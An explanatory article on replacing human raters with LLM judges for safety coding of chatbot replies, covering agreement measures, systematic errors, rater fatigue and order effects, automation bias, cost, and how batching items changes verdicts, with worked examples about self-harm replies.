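# LLM judges in place of human raters for safety coding: systematic errors, inconsistency and automation bias

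## What safety coding is and how a model does it

Safety coding means sorting AI outputs into safety-relevant categories, such as safe and unsafe, according to written rules. The term "coding" comes from the social sciences, where researchers code interviews or news articles by assigning each passage to a category. The rules make up a codebook, which defines each category and specifies how to classify at least some borderline cases. Human raters used to do this work, but AI developers and researchers now give much of it to LLM judges. An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that receives the codebook in its instructions and returns a category, called its verdict, for each item.

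Safety coding usually produces one number, such as a developer's report that 5% of a chatbot's replies were unsafe. The number depends partly on the chatbot, but also on which replies the developer sampled, how the codebook defines "unsafe", and who or what applied the codebook. Readers take the number as a fact about the chatbot, though any of these other factors can change it while the chatbot stays the same.

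The running example is an imaginary set of 1,000 chatbot replies to users who mention self-harm. Each reply is to be coded safe or unsafe, and careful human coders would mark 50 of them unsafe.

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had clinicians and LLM judges rate the same 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users at varying risk of suicide. The researchers work for Spring Health, the mental health company that developed the benchmark they were checking. Their codebook has five dimensions: whether the chatbot detects possible risk, asks about it directly, guides the user to human help, keeps the conversation supportive, and respects its limits as an AI. One serious failure on a dimension, such as offering no crisis resources when the user needs them, is enough for a rating of "High Potential for Harm". Clinicians completed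 a 30-item form to reach this rating, which a summary may later shorten to "unsafe".

These procedures are needed because users' intentions in these conversations are often ambiguous, as Anthropic has acknowledged, and so is the right answer. For example, a reply might discourage self-harm, give a helpline number and then suggest holding ice cubes instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports the model's safety tests, treats such suggestions as undesirable because clinicians dispute them and research has not shown that they meaningfully reduce self-harm. Two careful coders could easily code this reply differently if their codebook doesn't mention substitutes for self-harm.

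### From a reply to a percentage

Before a model can code anything, someone has to decide what counts as one item. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), which introduces a Chinese safety benchmark, separates risky queries from unsafe responses. A user's message can be alarming even when the reply is fine. A judge needs to see the message to determine whether the user needed a helpline, but a judge that receives both may end up grading the message instead of the reply. The score can also depend on whether the item is a single message or a longer conversation. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1, without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds), gave harmless replies to 99.30% of single messages posing a potential self-harm risk, but behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of longer conversations, give or take 14 points. Either figure could be called the model's self-harm score.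 The unit of coding explains only some of the gap between them, because the longer tests also use a simulated user with scripted tactics.

Next, the program pastes the item into a prompt with the codebook and an instruction on the answer's format, for instance that the last line must read "VERDICT: SAFE" or "VERDICT: UNSAFE". *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) treats every combination of a model and a prompt as a separate judge, and covers 37 models and five types of prompt. This is sensible because rewording the codebook creates a new measuring instrument even when the model is unchanged. Bentley and colleagues gave their judges the same item text and instructions that the clinicians had, so different rules can't be the cause of a disagreement between them.

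The program then sends the model the prompt and settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each next token, or word fragment. Even at temperature zero, the same prompt can produce different verdicts, largely because of how servers carry out the arithmetic.

The judge returns text, and a program has to find the verdict in it. This step can cause trouble. A simple search for the word "safe" will also match "unsafe", and a search for an exact last line will fail if the judge adds a closing remark, even when the verdict is obvious to a human reader. Sometimes the text contains no verdict, or no text arrives, because the judge refused to discuss self-harm or the connection failed. Retry logic, the rules for asking again, covers these cases. If the retries fail, the item has a missing verdict.

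The last step is to combine the verdicts and calculate the unsafe rate. A reply may have several verdicts, from repeated runs, different judges or different dimensions, and a rule must reduce them to one. Taking the most severe verdict produces an unsafe rate at least as high as a majority vote over the same verdicts. The program then divides the number of unsafe replies by the number of replies counted, so the rate depends on how the analyst treats missing verdicts. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 replies have no verdict and the judge flags 49 of the other 980. The unsafe rate is 5.0% if the analyst drops the missing items, 4.9% if they count as safe and 6.9% if they count as unsafe.

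### Published figures that rest on such pipelines

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports scores on conversations representative of hard cases in real use. The metric is "not_unsafe", the share of replies that do not break the relevant OpenAI policy. In the standard self-harm category, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 0.945 and GPT-5.5 scores 0.917. According to OpenAI's October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 system card, "LLM-based grading models" apply this metric.

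In the July 2026 card, OpenAI also predicted that disallowed mental health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. To make this forecast, it took past ChatGPT conversations, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and labelled the results automatically. OpenAI warns that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviors. A rate of 0.02% is 20 replies in 100,000, so a labeller that wrongly flagged one safe reply in a thousand would add about 100 false alarms to those 20. The comparison between two models is more reliable than either rate, provided the labeller errs equally often on both.

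Comparisons across documents are less reliable. OpenAI advises against them because policies, graders and datasets change over time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the advice, though the metric is now called "safe completion rate". Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 put the harmless response rate of an older model, Claude Fable 5, at 98.51% in the claude.ai app. In September, Anthropic reported 99.54% for the same model, which means the share of replies that failed the test had dropped by about two thirds. Anthropic attributes such differences to "routine evaluation updates", which could include new test prompts as well as new grading.

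The cleanest evidence that the choice of judge alone can change the measured compliance rate comes from *MUSE* (2026), which describes a platform for safety testing. Its developers gave the same 190 conversation turns to two judges, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, with an identical prompt at temperature zero. GPT-4o labeled 12.1% of turns as the tested model complying with the attacker, while GPT-5.2 labeled 4.7% that way. The developers chose GPT-5.2, partly because GPT-4o was also playing the attacker and was one of the models under test. That choice seems reasonable, but using GPT-4o would have made the headline rate on this sample more than two and a half times as high.

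### Measuring agreement and error

The two MUSE judges agreed on 83.7% of items. This figure is percent agreement, the share of items that two raters put in the same category. It is easy to understand but often nearly useless for safety coding, because most replies are safe and two raters who label almost everything "safe" will usually agree.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected if each rater handed out labels at random in their usual proportions. Then:

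kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If a judge labels all 1,000 replies in the running example safe, it matches the human coders on the 950 safe replies, so p_o is 0.95. The humans label 95% of replies safe and the judge labels 100% safe, so p_e is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0, which is also 0.95. The numerator of kappa is therefore zero, and so is kappa. Reporting only the 95% agreement with human experts would be accurate, but it would hide the judge's failure to detect any unsafe replies.

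Krippendorff's alpha uses the same idea but is calculated from disagreement, as 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can handle more than two raters and missing data, so studies with rotating raters tend to prefer it. For the judge that labels everything safe, alpha is about −0.03.

Neither coefficient shows whether a judge tends to pass unsafe items or flag safe ones. Finding out requires reference labels from careful human coding and two more measures. Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe items that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of truly safe items that it passes. The table applies all these measures to three imaginary judges of the 1,000 replies, 50 of which are unsafe.

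| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Agreement | Kappa | Reported unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels everything safe | 0% (0 of 50) | 100% (950 of 950) | 95.0% | 0.00 | 0.0% |
| Raises many false alarms | 80% (40 of 50) | 96% (912 of 950) | 95.2% | 0.60 | 7.8% |
| Makes errors that cancel out | 80% (40 of 50) | 98.9% (940 of 950) | 98.0% | 0.79 | 5.0% |

Percent agreement is nearly the same for the judge that finds none of the 50 unsafe replies and the one that finds 40. The judge in the bottom row misses ten unsafe replies but also flags ten safe ones, so its overall rate of unsafe replies is exactly right. That may be good enough for a published percentage, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to find and fix the ten missed replies.

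Results close to the top row occur in practice. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), six judges rated the same chatbot answers in English and in five translations. Many of the answers gave advice in regulated fields such as finance. Command-A's verdicts on whether the answers were safe matched across languages 98.67% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.09. GPT-4o-Mini's verdicts matched 100% of the time, and its alpha was undefined, because alpha divides by expected disagreement, which is zero when a judge always gives the same label. However, when one label dominates, a few mismatches can lower alpha sharply, so the paper reports both measures. A low alpha on such data may only mean that there are too few unsafe items to show whether the judge can recognize one.

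The remaining measure, the flip rate, is the share of verdicts that change between two conditions or repeated runs. It needs no reference labels. If 30 of the 1,000 verdicts differ between two runs, the flip rate is 3%. Some researchers instead count the items that change at least once over many runs, which gives a higher figure for the same judge, so a flip rate is hard to interpret without its definition. Verdicts can also flip without changing the overall result. If 15 replies flip to unsafe and 15 flip to safe, the reported rate of unsafe replies stays the same.

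### Four problems that are easy to confuse

A judge is randomly inconsistent when it gives different verdicts on the same reply even though nothing relevant has changed. Bentley and colleagues found little of this in their four judges. Over five runs on the same conversations, each judge agreed with itself at an alpha between 0.92 and 0.98.

The same judges missed many cases that the clinicians' consensus rated "High Potential for Harm", with sensitivity ranging from 77.4% to 84.9%. Some of these apparent misses may be the clinicians' errors, since the clinicians were unanimous on only about three quarters of the ratings and their alpha was 0.77. Misses that recur on every run are systematic errors, which lean in the same direction each time, so rerunning the judge does not correct them. Among the MUSE judges, GPT-4o showed such a lean, giving the more permissive label on all 14 items where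 the judges disagreed about whether the model had complied. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, all seven judges missed most of the unsafe responses when attackers used acrostics, texts whose initial letters spell out a message. Judges can also err in the other direction, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) documents how such errors can inflate the reported success of attacks.

Validity concerns whether a category in the codebook captures the harm that people care about. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) borrows a scheme from political science with four levels: a broad background concept, the precise definition that researchers adopt, the procedure for scoring it, and the scores. In that scheme, random error affects reliability, and all systematic error counts against validity. For safety coding, it helps to separate systematic errors in which the judge departs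 from the codebook from those in which the codebook departs from the harm. The remedy for the first kind is a better judge or prompt, but with the second kind, a better judge only applies the wrong rule more faithfully.

A codebook for self-harm could well be wrong. According to Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and civil society groups, the industry has not agreed on how to identify suicidal thoughts or on what an appropriate reply looks like. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) found that one open model, OLMo-2-32b, became less likely to invite further conversation as users gave more signs of risk, which goes against clinical best practice. If a codebook counts only dangerous information and encouragement as unsafe, even a judge that applies it perfectly will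 pass replies that fail to invite further conversation. A codebook can also be too strict. Anthropic describes its grading of single harmful requests as deliberately conservative. It flagged many replies about illegal drugs that actively discouraged use, because they included procedural detail. Strict grading is useful for finding failures, but the resulting percentage is hard to read as a rate of harm.

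Leaving the category vague does not avoid the problem, because the judge will then apply its own definition. Vishnubhotla and colleagues asked their judges whether each response was safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice in regulated fields unsafe, reasoning that a language model should not give such advice at all. The other judges mostly marked it safe. The judges had not been told which meaning of "safe" to apply, so it is hard to call either side mistaken.

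Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for themselves. The term describes the reviewer's behavior, whether or not the judge is accurate. In safety coding, automation bias can hide the judge's systematic errors and inconsistency. Suppose a reviewer goes through the 1,000 replies with the verdicts of the judge that raises many false alarms already on the screen, and accepts them all. The resulting human labels agree perfectly with the judge. The judge's sensitivity, computed from those labels, is 100%, and the ten unsafe replies it missed are recorded as safe and confirmed by a human. Bentley and colleagues avoided this by having clinicians rate the conversations independently before comparing their ratings with the judge's.

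## Deciding whether a model should replace human raters

A person who codes 1,000 chatbot replies about self-harm gets tired and may apply the codebook more loosely in the third week than in the first. Their verdict on one reply may also depend on the reply before it. The developer has to pay for every hour, and the rater spends those hours reading about suicide. An LLM judge can code the same replies overnight, treat the last one like the first, and repeat the job when the developer releases a new version of the chatbot. This argument for replacing human raters works as long as the judge does no worse than they do, and they may be less consistent than the codebook suggests.

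### What a fresh call guarantees

The setup guarantees some of these advantages, provided the program sends each reply in its own call. The model then receives only the codebook and one reply, and its weights, the numbers set in training, don't change while it works. It therefore can't tire, and neither the previous reply nor the position in the queue can affect a verdict. The guarantee no longer holds if the program puts several replies into one prompt or leaves earlier verdicts in the conversation, because models show order effects too.

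An LLM judge's ratings are free from drift only while the model, prompt and settings stay the same. Reiter, Kern and colleagues point out in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) that a provider can change a model without changing its name.

A fresh call also doesn't ensure that the verdict is right, or that an equally sensible prompt would have produced the same one. Reiter and colleagues tested the second point by having seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech under 12 task designs, which varied, for example, whether the prompt asked about both at once. Repeated runs of the same design agreed closely, with a median kappa of 0.91, but the median between different designs was 0.76.

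The team then compared the models with people, using 44,900 human ratings of the same tweets from five versions of the labeling task. The share of tweets labeled as hate speech had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across the human versions and 5.1 points across six comparable model designs. For offensive language, the figures were 3.3 and 4.6. The human and model versions differed in other ways, and the seven models included no Claude or Gemini, so the exact ratios may not carry over. But a developer who replaces human raters with an LLM judge may reduce variation from the first item to the last and add variation between prompts. The added variation is easy to miss because each prompt gives consistent results on its own.

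Rewording a judge's scoring rules may affect its scores less than restructuring them. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had models play users with psychiatric vulnerabilities and used a judge to score the chatbots' replies. When they paraphrased the judge's scoring rules twice and kept the format fixed, agreement between the versions was 0.96, where 1 means identical scores.

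Judging each item in a fresh call also has a drawback. Human raters remember earlier items, which can help them notice that the codebook is unclear. *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (Matveyenko, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested Muse, a coding tool from the RAND Corporation that is unrelated to the MUSE safety platform. Two of the researchers sorted the tool's errors by cause. Their average kappa was 0.11 in the first round and 0.91 after several meetings to settle what the categories meant. A model that sees every item for the first time can't clarify the categories this way, so a person has to spot the ambiguity and rewrite the rules.

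### How much human raters tire and drift

Researchers have found that human coding can get worse over a long job, but they have mostly inferred fatigue from the labels rather than measuring it directly.

For *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language. Almost all the tweets came in seven batches of 500. The students' agreement, measured with a variant of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 in the training round to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The researchers took the longer runs, which were clearest for two of the students, as a sign that they were labeling without much thought.

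That reading is plausible but far from certain. About 15% of the tweets were positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. If they arrived in random order, even a fully attentive rater would produce runs of the same label averaging about 1.6 tweets, and a slightly more uneven mix in the later batches would make those runs longer.

The strongest predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last student's label on the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labeled a tweet within a minute of each other and 0.65 when the gap was more than a day. Later batches had longer gaps, averaging more than 20 days in the seventh, and the researchers suspect coursework and exams were the reason. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the gap from that of a long job, especially with three students at one university. Labeling speed did not help identify disagreements. The students went from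 about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but they spent no less time on the tweets they disagreed on than on the others.

The RAND team's evidence is more indirect. They compared their tool's codes with existing human codes for 1,080 Reddit posts about eating disorders and dieting. The tool's false positives and false negatives both rose modestly over roughly the last fifth of the posts. Matveyenko and colleagues suggest that the human coders were getting tired or drifting. That explanation assumes that people coded the posts in the order of the file and that the hard posts weren't bunched at the end. It also assumes that the model stayed consistent while the people changed, which is awkward in an argument about whether models should replace people.

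Crowd workers may also put in less effort as a job goes on. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a study of workers judging possible misinformation, reports that the average time per statement fell from 222 seconds in the first of four batches to 140 in the last, while quality declined in the later batches. Workers also ran fewer searches for evidence as a task went on, which the study attributes to fatigue, boredom or learning. The drop in quality fits poorly with learning, although learning could explain the shorter times.

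Supervision may keep drift small. Bentley and colleagues checked their six clinicians' agreement after every 30 conversations and gave them feedback. Alpha was 0.81 for the first set, 0.78 for the first two combined and 0.77 for all three, a decline well within the margin of error. The team doesn't know how much drift there would have been without the check-ins. Such supervision would also be much harder with 90,000 conversations than with the study's 90.

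### Order effects in human judgment

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, describe an earlier experiment in which the order of two questions about a tweet changed the answers. Annotators labeled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came first, and 39.3% when the question about offensive language came first. Replacing the annotators with an LLM judge would not automatically solve this problem, because it arises within a single item, and a prompt that asks both questions still has to put one first.

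Rating each item in a fresh call does remove the effect of the previous item. Some of the best evidence for this effect comes from outside text labeling. *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) examined decisions by US asylum judges, loan officers in India and baseball umpires. In all three settings, people tended to avoid streaks. After a "yes", the next case was less likely to get a "yes", regardless of its merits.

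The three settings make up for each other's weaknesses. Asylum courts assign cases to judges at random, but nobody can say which decisions were correct. In the loan officer experiment, the researchers randomized the order of real applications and knew their true quality. For the umpires, cameras and sensors recorded where each pitch went. The bias was stronger after longer streaks and among less experienced people, and weaker when people were paid more for accuracy. The researchers attribute it mainly to a mistaken belief that streaks rarely happen by chance, but they can't completely rule out that people were instead comparing each case with the one before.

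In a 2014 draft marked preliminary, the researchers estimate that the bias reversed up to 2% of asylum decisions and up to 9% of decisions by loan officers who were on flat pay and whose approval rates were not extreme. Umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike right after calling one, and the effect doubled for pitches near the edge of the strike zone. The bias might affect borderline replies in safety coding in the same way, though none of these three settings involved coding text.

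The draft also has a formula that helps to apply the result to safety coding. Let *a* be the usual share of "yes" decisions, and *b* the drop in the probability of a "yes" after another "yes". The share of decisions that the bias reverses is then:

2 × *b* × *a* × (1 − *a*)

If *b* is 2 percentage points, the bias reverses about ten verdicts when half of the 1,000 replies are unsafe, and about two when only 50 are, as in the running example. The formula also assumes that the bias leaves the overall rate unchanged, so these errors would put the wrong replies on the unsafe list without changing the published percentage. A developer who mainly wants that percentage therefore gains little from removing this bias.

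The Setswana students seemed to do the opposite of avoiding streaks, since their runs of identical labels got longer. People may avoid streaks at some points in a long job and fall into them at others, and correcting for either tendency would require knowing which dominates.

### Cost and exposure to disturbing text

Weilnhammer and colleagues paid 27 doctors $65 per session to rate how concerning a chatbot's behavior was in exchanges with a simulated user. A typical session covered 16 exchanges in 22 minutes, and the 31 sessions produced 488 ratings at about $4 each. At these rates, having one doctor rate all 6,329 exchanges in the study would have cost about $26,000 and taken roughly 145 hours. The LLM judge scored the exchanges on more than a dozen kinds of risk, producing over 90,000 ratings.

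A large AI developer could easily afford $26,000 once. The expense is harder to justify when the developer wants three clinicians per item, as Bentley and colleagues had, and a new round of ratings for every new model. Even with an LLM judge, the developer would still have to pay people to write the codebook and label a sample to check the judge.

Using an LLM judge can also reduce human raters' exposure to disturbing text. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 30,000 chatbot replies to questions about suicide. Two people coded 300 of them, and a third settled their disagreements. An LLM judge coded the full set, which spared people from coding the other 99%.

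Using a model spares people from reading messages about suicide, but it is unclear how much harm this prevents. Bentley and colleagues gave their clinicians access to mental health support and debriefed them afterwards. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) used raters from its own research team, who could pause or stop whenever they wanted. Neither study reports measuring how the reading affected the raters. The welfare argument is still good, since there is no reason to make people read thousands of these messages for no benefit, but it supports using a model only if the model's ratings are good enough to use.

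### Safety tasks where judges matched people

Four studies from 2026 compared LLM judges with human raters on mental health safety tasks and also measured how well the raters agreed with each other. Agreement among raters matters because a judge can hardly be expected to agree with people who disagree among themselves. Each row of the table uses a different measure, so the human and judge figures are comparable only within a row.

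| Study | What the raters decided | Measure | Between people | With the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bentley and colleagues | Rating on each of five safety dimensions | Alpha | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Cantor and colleagues | Whether the reply answers the question directly | Kappa | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | How concerning the reply is, from 1 to 10 | Correlation | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues | Which type of crisis a message shows, if any | Kappa | 0.55 | 0.65 |
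| Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues | How appropriate the reply is, from 1 to 5 | Within one point | 95% | 84% |

Bentley and colleagues' headline result is higher than the one in the table. Their main judge, GPT-4o, agreed with the clinicians' consensus at an alpha of 0.81, but a consensus of three people is easier to agree with because it is less noisy than any one of them. When the team treated GPT-4o as one more rater alongside the clinicians, alpha was 0.76, compared with 0.77 among the clinicians alone. The judge was about as consistent with the clinicians as they were with each other, which is a strong result for such a difficult task. Even with this level of agreement, cases of serious potential harm were still missed, as described earlier.

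Cantor and colleagues got the highest agreement, on a task with two categories. Their judge, GPT-4o mini, decided whether each reply was direct, meaning that it gave specific information or guidance that answered the question. This is much easier than deciding whether the reply was safe. Giving a crisis line to someone who asks for advice about suicidal thoughts counts as direct, and so does answering a question about which methods are most lethal. In an earlier study, 13 clinicians had already done the hard part of the safety judgment by rating the risk of answering each of the 30 questions.

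Even on this task, the judge and the human coders agreed least where mistakes matter most. They disagreed on 11 of the 300 replies, and nine of these were to questions in the two highest risk groups. The judge also had each question's risk group, which the human coders didn't, so they weren't doing quite the same task. It's hard to tell whether this helped or hurt.

### What it means to agree more than two doctors do

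In Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, the judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with a single doctor's, which is modest but higher than the 0.41 between two doctors. This is partly because a single doctor's rating is noisy. Suppose each rating combines an assessment that all the doctors share with personal noise. A judge that reproduced the shared assessment perfectly would then correlate with any one doctor at the square root of 0.41, or 0.64. The actual judge reached about three quarters of that maximum. On the same assumptions, it tracked the shared assessment about as well as the average of two doctors' ratings would, and less well than the average of three.

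This favors the judge, since few developers will pay for two doctors per item. But the figure for two doctors comes from only 104 exchanges, so the gap between 0.41 and 0.49 could easily be chance. Of the 27 doctors, 17 didn't state a specialty, and none of the others was a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist on the research team who scored whole conversations agreed with the judge much more closely, at 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

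The researchers also subtracted each doctor's average before calculating the correlations. This removes differences in the doctors' harshness, but the correlations then measure only agreement about which exchanges were more worrying than others. A judge that scored every exchange two points too low would have the same correlation, but would report far fewer unsafe replies if the developer counted every reply above a fixed score as unsafe.

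### Which tasks suit a judge

*Between Help and Harm* is useful here because it tested the same model, GPT-4o mini, on two tasks. When the model sorted 206 user messages into six types of crisis or none, it agreed with four experts better than they agreed with each other. When it rated how appropriate chatbot replies were, it did worse than a second human rater. In the sorting task, the experts often disagreed about whether a message showed an anxiety crisis or no crisis, and the model confused the same categories. It did well at sorting partly because the experts' agreement was a low standard to beat, so the result shouldn't reassure a developer who needs to tell those two categories apart.

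Clear definitions seem to help models match human coders more than having few categories does. Matveyenko and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.71 between models and human coders for 11 codes with clear definitions. An earlier test with GPT-4o averaged 0.23 for more abstract codes, such as an author's attitude or whether language is offensive. The 0.71 somewhat overstates agreement, because the researchers combined three models and tuned the cutoff for each code to fit the human labels. Even then, hate speech reached only 0.46, although it had a definition and a yes-or-no answer. Definitions help less when applying them requires guessing what the writer meant.

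A model is also better suited to replace human raters when the relevant behavior is explicit. Bentley and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed better with clinicians when the simulated user was at imminent risk or spoke openly about it, though these groups were small. In the same study, clinicians gave "diagnosed the user with a specific condition" as a reason for serious concern in 27 of 270 ratings (10%), while GPT-4o gave that reason in 1 of 90. A chatbot can hint at a diagnosis without stating it, and a judge that checks for an explicit one may pass the reply.

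Even a question that seems to be about overt content can require judgment. A rater can easily check whether a reply contains a crisis number, but must judge how serious the risk was to decide whether the user needed one. The clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study disagreed 34% of the time on the dimension that covers guiding users to human care, compared with 25% overall.

A developer can therefore replace human raters for only part of the codebook. For the 1,000 replies about self-harm, a judge could check whether each reply gives a crisis number or describes a method. Clinicians could then spend their time on the replies where safety depends on the user's situation, such as those that suggest holding ice cubes as a substitute for self-harm.

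## Showing items to the judge: order, batches and earlier scores

A program that judges each of the 1,000 replies about self-harm in its own call sends the codebook 1,000 times. If it batches the replies, putting 25 in each prompt and asking for a verdict on each, it sends the codebook only 40 times. Xie and Alanwar note in *Judged in Company* (2026) that Anthropic's documentation recommends batching for moderation that doesn't have to happen in real time. But batching removes the protection from order effects that a fresh call for each item provides.

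### Why a verdict depends on the rest of the batch

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. When the model writes the twelfth verdict in a batch of 25, the preceding text includes all 25 replies and its own first eleven verdicts. Nothing in the usual design of these models makes the twelfth verdict depend only on the twelfth reply. Instructing the model to judge each reply separately doesn't ensure this either. When Xie and Alanwar had models grade students' science answers, the prompt stated that each answer is graded on its own, but the grades still changed with the batch.

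In one case, the small model Qwen3-4B marked a correct answer as correct when grading it alone. When the same answer appeared in three random batches, the model marked it partly correct in two and correct in the third. It assigned each of these grades a probability of at least 85%, so a check for low confidence would not have caught the inconsistency.

The researchers also tested how much of the effect comes from the earlier verdicts and how much from the other items' texts. They stopped the model just before it wrote one item's verdict and replaced its earlier verdicts with verdicts from another batch, keeping the texts the same. This changed 7–23% of the verdicts that followed, depending on the model and task. Replacing the other items' texts and keeping the earlier verdicts changed 9–26%. Some of these changes may come from the mismatch between texts and verdicts, which wouldn't occur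 in normal use. Still, hiding the earlier verdicts from the judge would probably remove only part of the effect.

### How many verdicts change with the batch

Xie and Alanwar used 2,000 items for each of three tasks. In the task closest to safety coding, models graded the harm in social media comments from 0 (safe) to 4 (dangerous). Comments counted as harmful from level 2, which covers insults and harassment aimed at a person. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters graded every comment on its own, then three more times in batches of 25, with the comments randomly divided into new batches each time.

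Randomly regrouping the items into different batches changed 13–16% of the harm verdicts, depending on the model. The range was 11–22% across both the harm task and the student answers. For comparison, the researchers also kept the batches fixed and made trivial changes to the prompt. Relabeling the items or rewording the instruction changed at most 4–7% of harm verdicts.

Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6–15% of their verdicts on the same two tasks. The strongest commercial models may change fewer still, but the study didn't test them. The researchers first noticed the effect in a closed model that moderates Chinese video comments. Grading 16 comments per request instead of one changed 9.2% of its verdicts on one test set and 10.7% on another.

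Almost none of this shows up in AUROC, the usual measure of accuracy, so a developer who checked only AUROC on labeled comments would have approved batching. AUROC is roughly the chance that a judge scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one. Batching changed it by between −0.033 and +0.010 for the five smaller models. For the larger models on the harm task, AUROC rose, although 8–15% of their harm verdicts changed between divisions.

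Accuracy can hold steady even when verdicts flip, because a judge can make the same number of errors on different items. Suppose a judge gets 25% of its safe-or-unsafe verdicts wrong under each of two ways of dividing the same items into batches. Its accuracy is 75% both times, but the share of verdicts that flip can range from zero, if it errs on the same items, to half, if it errs on completely different items.

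The overall rate of comments flagged as harmful can also hide changes in individual verdicts. GLM-4 flagged 48% of comments both alone and in batches, though about 16% of its verdicts differed. For other models the rate itself changed a lot. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of the comments alone and 31% in batches, while Granite went from 59% to 43%. If the comments had been a chatbot's replies, batching alone would have made the chatbot look much safer when judged by Gemma-4 or Granite. AUROC doesn't detect such shifts because it measures only how well a judge ranks the items.

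These percentages probably don't apply to the 1,000 replies about self-harm, most of which are plainly safe. On an easier task, predicting whether a customer gave a business at least four stars, dividing the items into different batches changed only 3–4% of verdicts. Batching matters most for ambiguous items, such as the replies that suggest holding ice cubes.

### The chance that one verdict flips

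Let *p* be the probability that the judge flags a particular reply when the batch is random. Two independent random batches then give that reply different verdicts with probability:

2*p*(1 − *p*)

If the judge flags a reply with probability *p* in each batch, its verdict flips between two batches with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), because it can flag the reply in the first and pass it in the second, or do the reverse. The verdict never flips for a reply that the judge flags in every batch or in none. It flips 18% of the time when *p* is 0.9 and half the time when *p* is 0.5.

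The expected flip rate is the average of this quantity over all items. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 replies get the same verdict in every batch, 60 have a *p* of 0.1 or 0.9, and 40 have a *p* of 0.5. The 60 replies produce about 11 flips and the 40 produce 20, for a flip rate of 3.1%. Even at this low rate, if the judge flags about 50 replies in each run, about 15 of those flagged in the second run will not have been flagged in the first.

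### Order, slot and neighbors

The judgment of an item in a batch can depend on the item's slot in the prompt, which other items share the prompt, and the order of those neighbors. To separate these influences, Xie and Alanwar compared four changes: reordering the neighbors while keeping the item in its slot, reordering the whole batch, replacing the neighbors while keeping the item in its slot, and dividing all the items into new batches.

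The researchers then estimated how much each influence contributes to the differences between batches, on an underlying scale of scores inferred from the flips. The order of the neighbors accounted for 42–69% and the slot for 9–32%. In the most precise runs, the choice of neighbors accounted for 11–22%. Verdicts in the first slot were the most stable. Reordering the other items changed 4% of these verdicts, compared with 10–12% in the other slots tested. This fits the idea that earlier verdicts affect later ones, since the first item has none before it.

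One proposed remedy is to judge the same batch in several orders and take the majority verdict for each item. With nine orders, which require nine times as much judging, 52–60% of the flips between batches remained. One reason is that reordering a batch doesn't change which items are judged together. But the researchers' statistical model predicts that 42–45% of the flips would remain after nine orders even if the other items in the batch had no effect.

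Voting reduces flips slowly because the flip rate depends on the square root of the variance that the batch adds to the scores. If the batch accounts for 10% of the variance and half of the items are above the cutoff, about 14% of verdicts flip. Reducing the batch's share to 1% still leaves 4.5% of verdicts flipping. A majority vote reduces flips even less than averaging the scores, because it ignores how close each score was to the cutoff.

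Drawing new neighbors each time an item is judged also averages out their influence, but the resulting verdicts don't always match those the judge gives to items shown alone. The majority verdict from fifteen random batches differed from the single-item verdict for 8–18% of items, compared with 11–20% for one batch. Batching therefore changes what the judge measures, much as rewording the codebook does.

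In four of the ten combinations of model and task, the majority verdict from fifteen batches matched the human label more often than the verdict from judging the item alone, among items where the two differed. The advantage of judging items alone is that a reply's verdict can't depend on which other replies are in the file.

### Batches and rare categories

Batching could be especially harmful to safety coding if it pushes judges toward flagging a moderate share of any batch. Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026) found some signs of this in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*. They had two models decide which papers to include in five reviews of software engineering research, judging the papers one at a time and in batches of 20. Batching changed 6–27% of Llama 3.3 70B's decisions and 1–14% of GPT-5-mini's.

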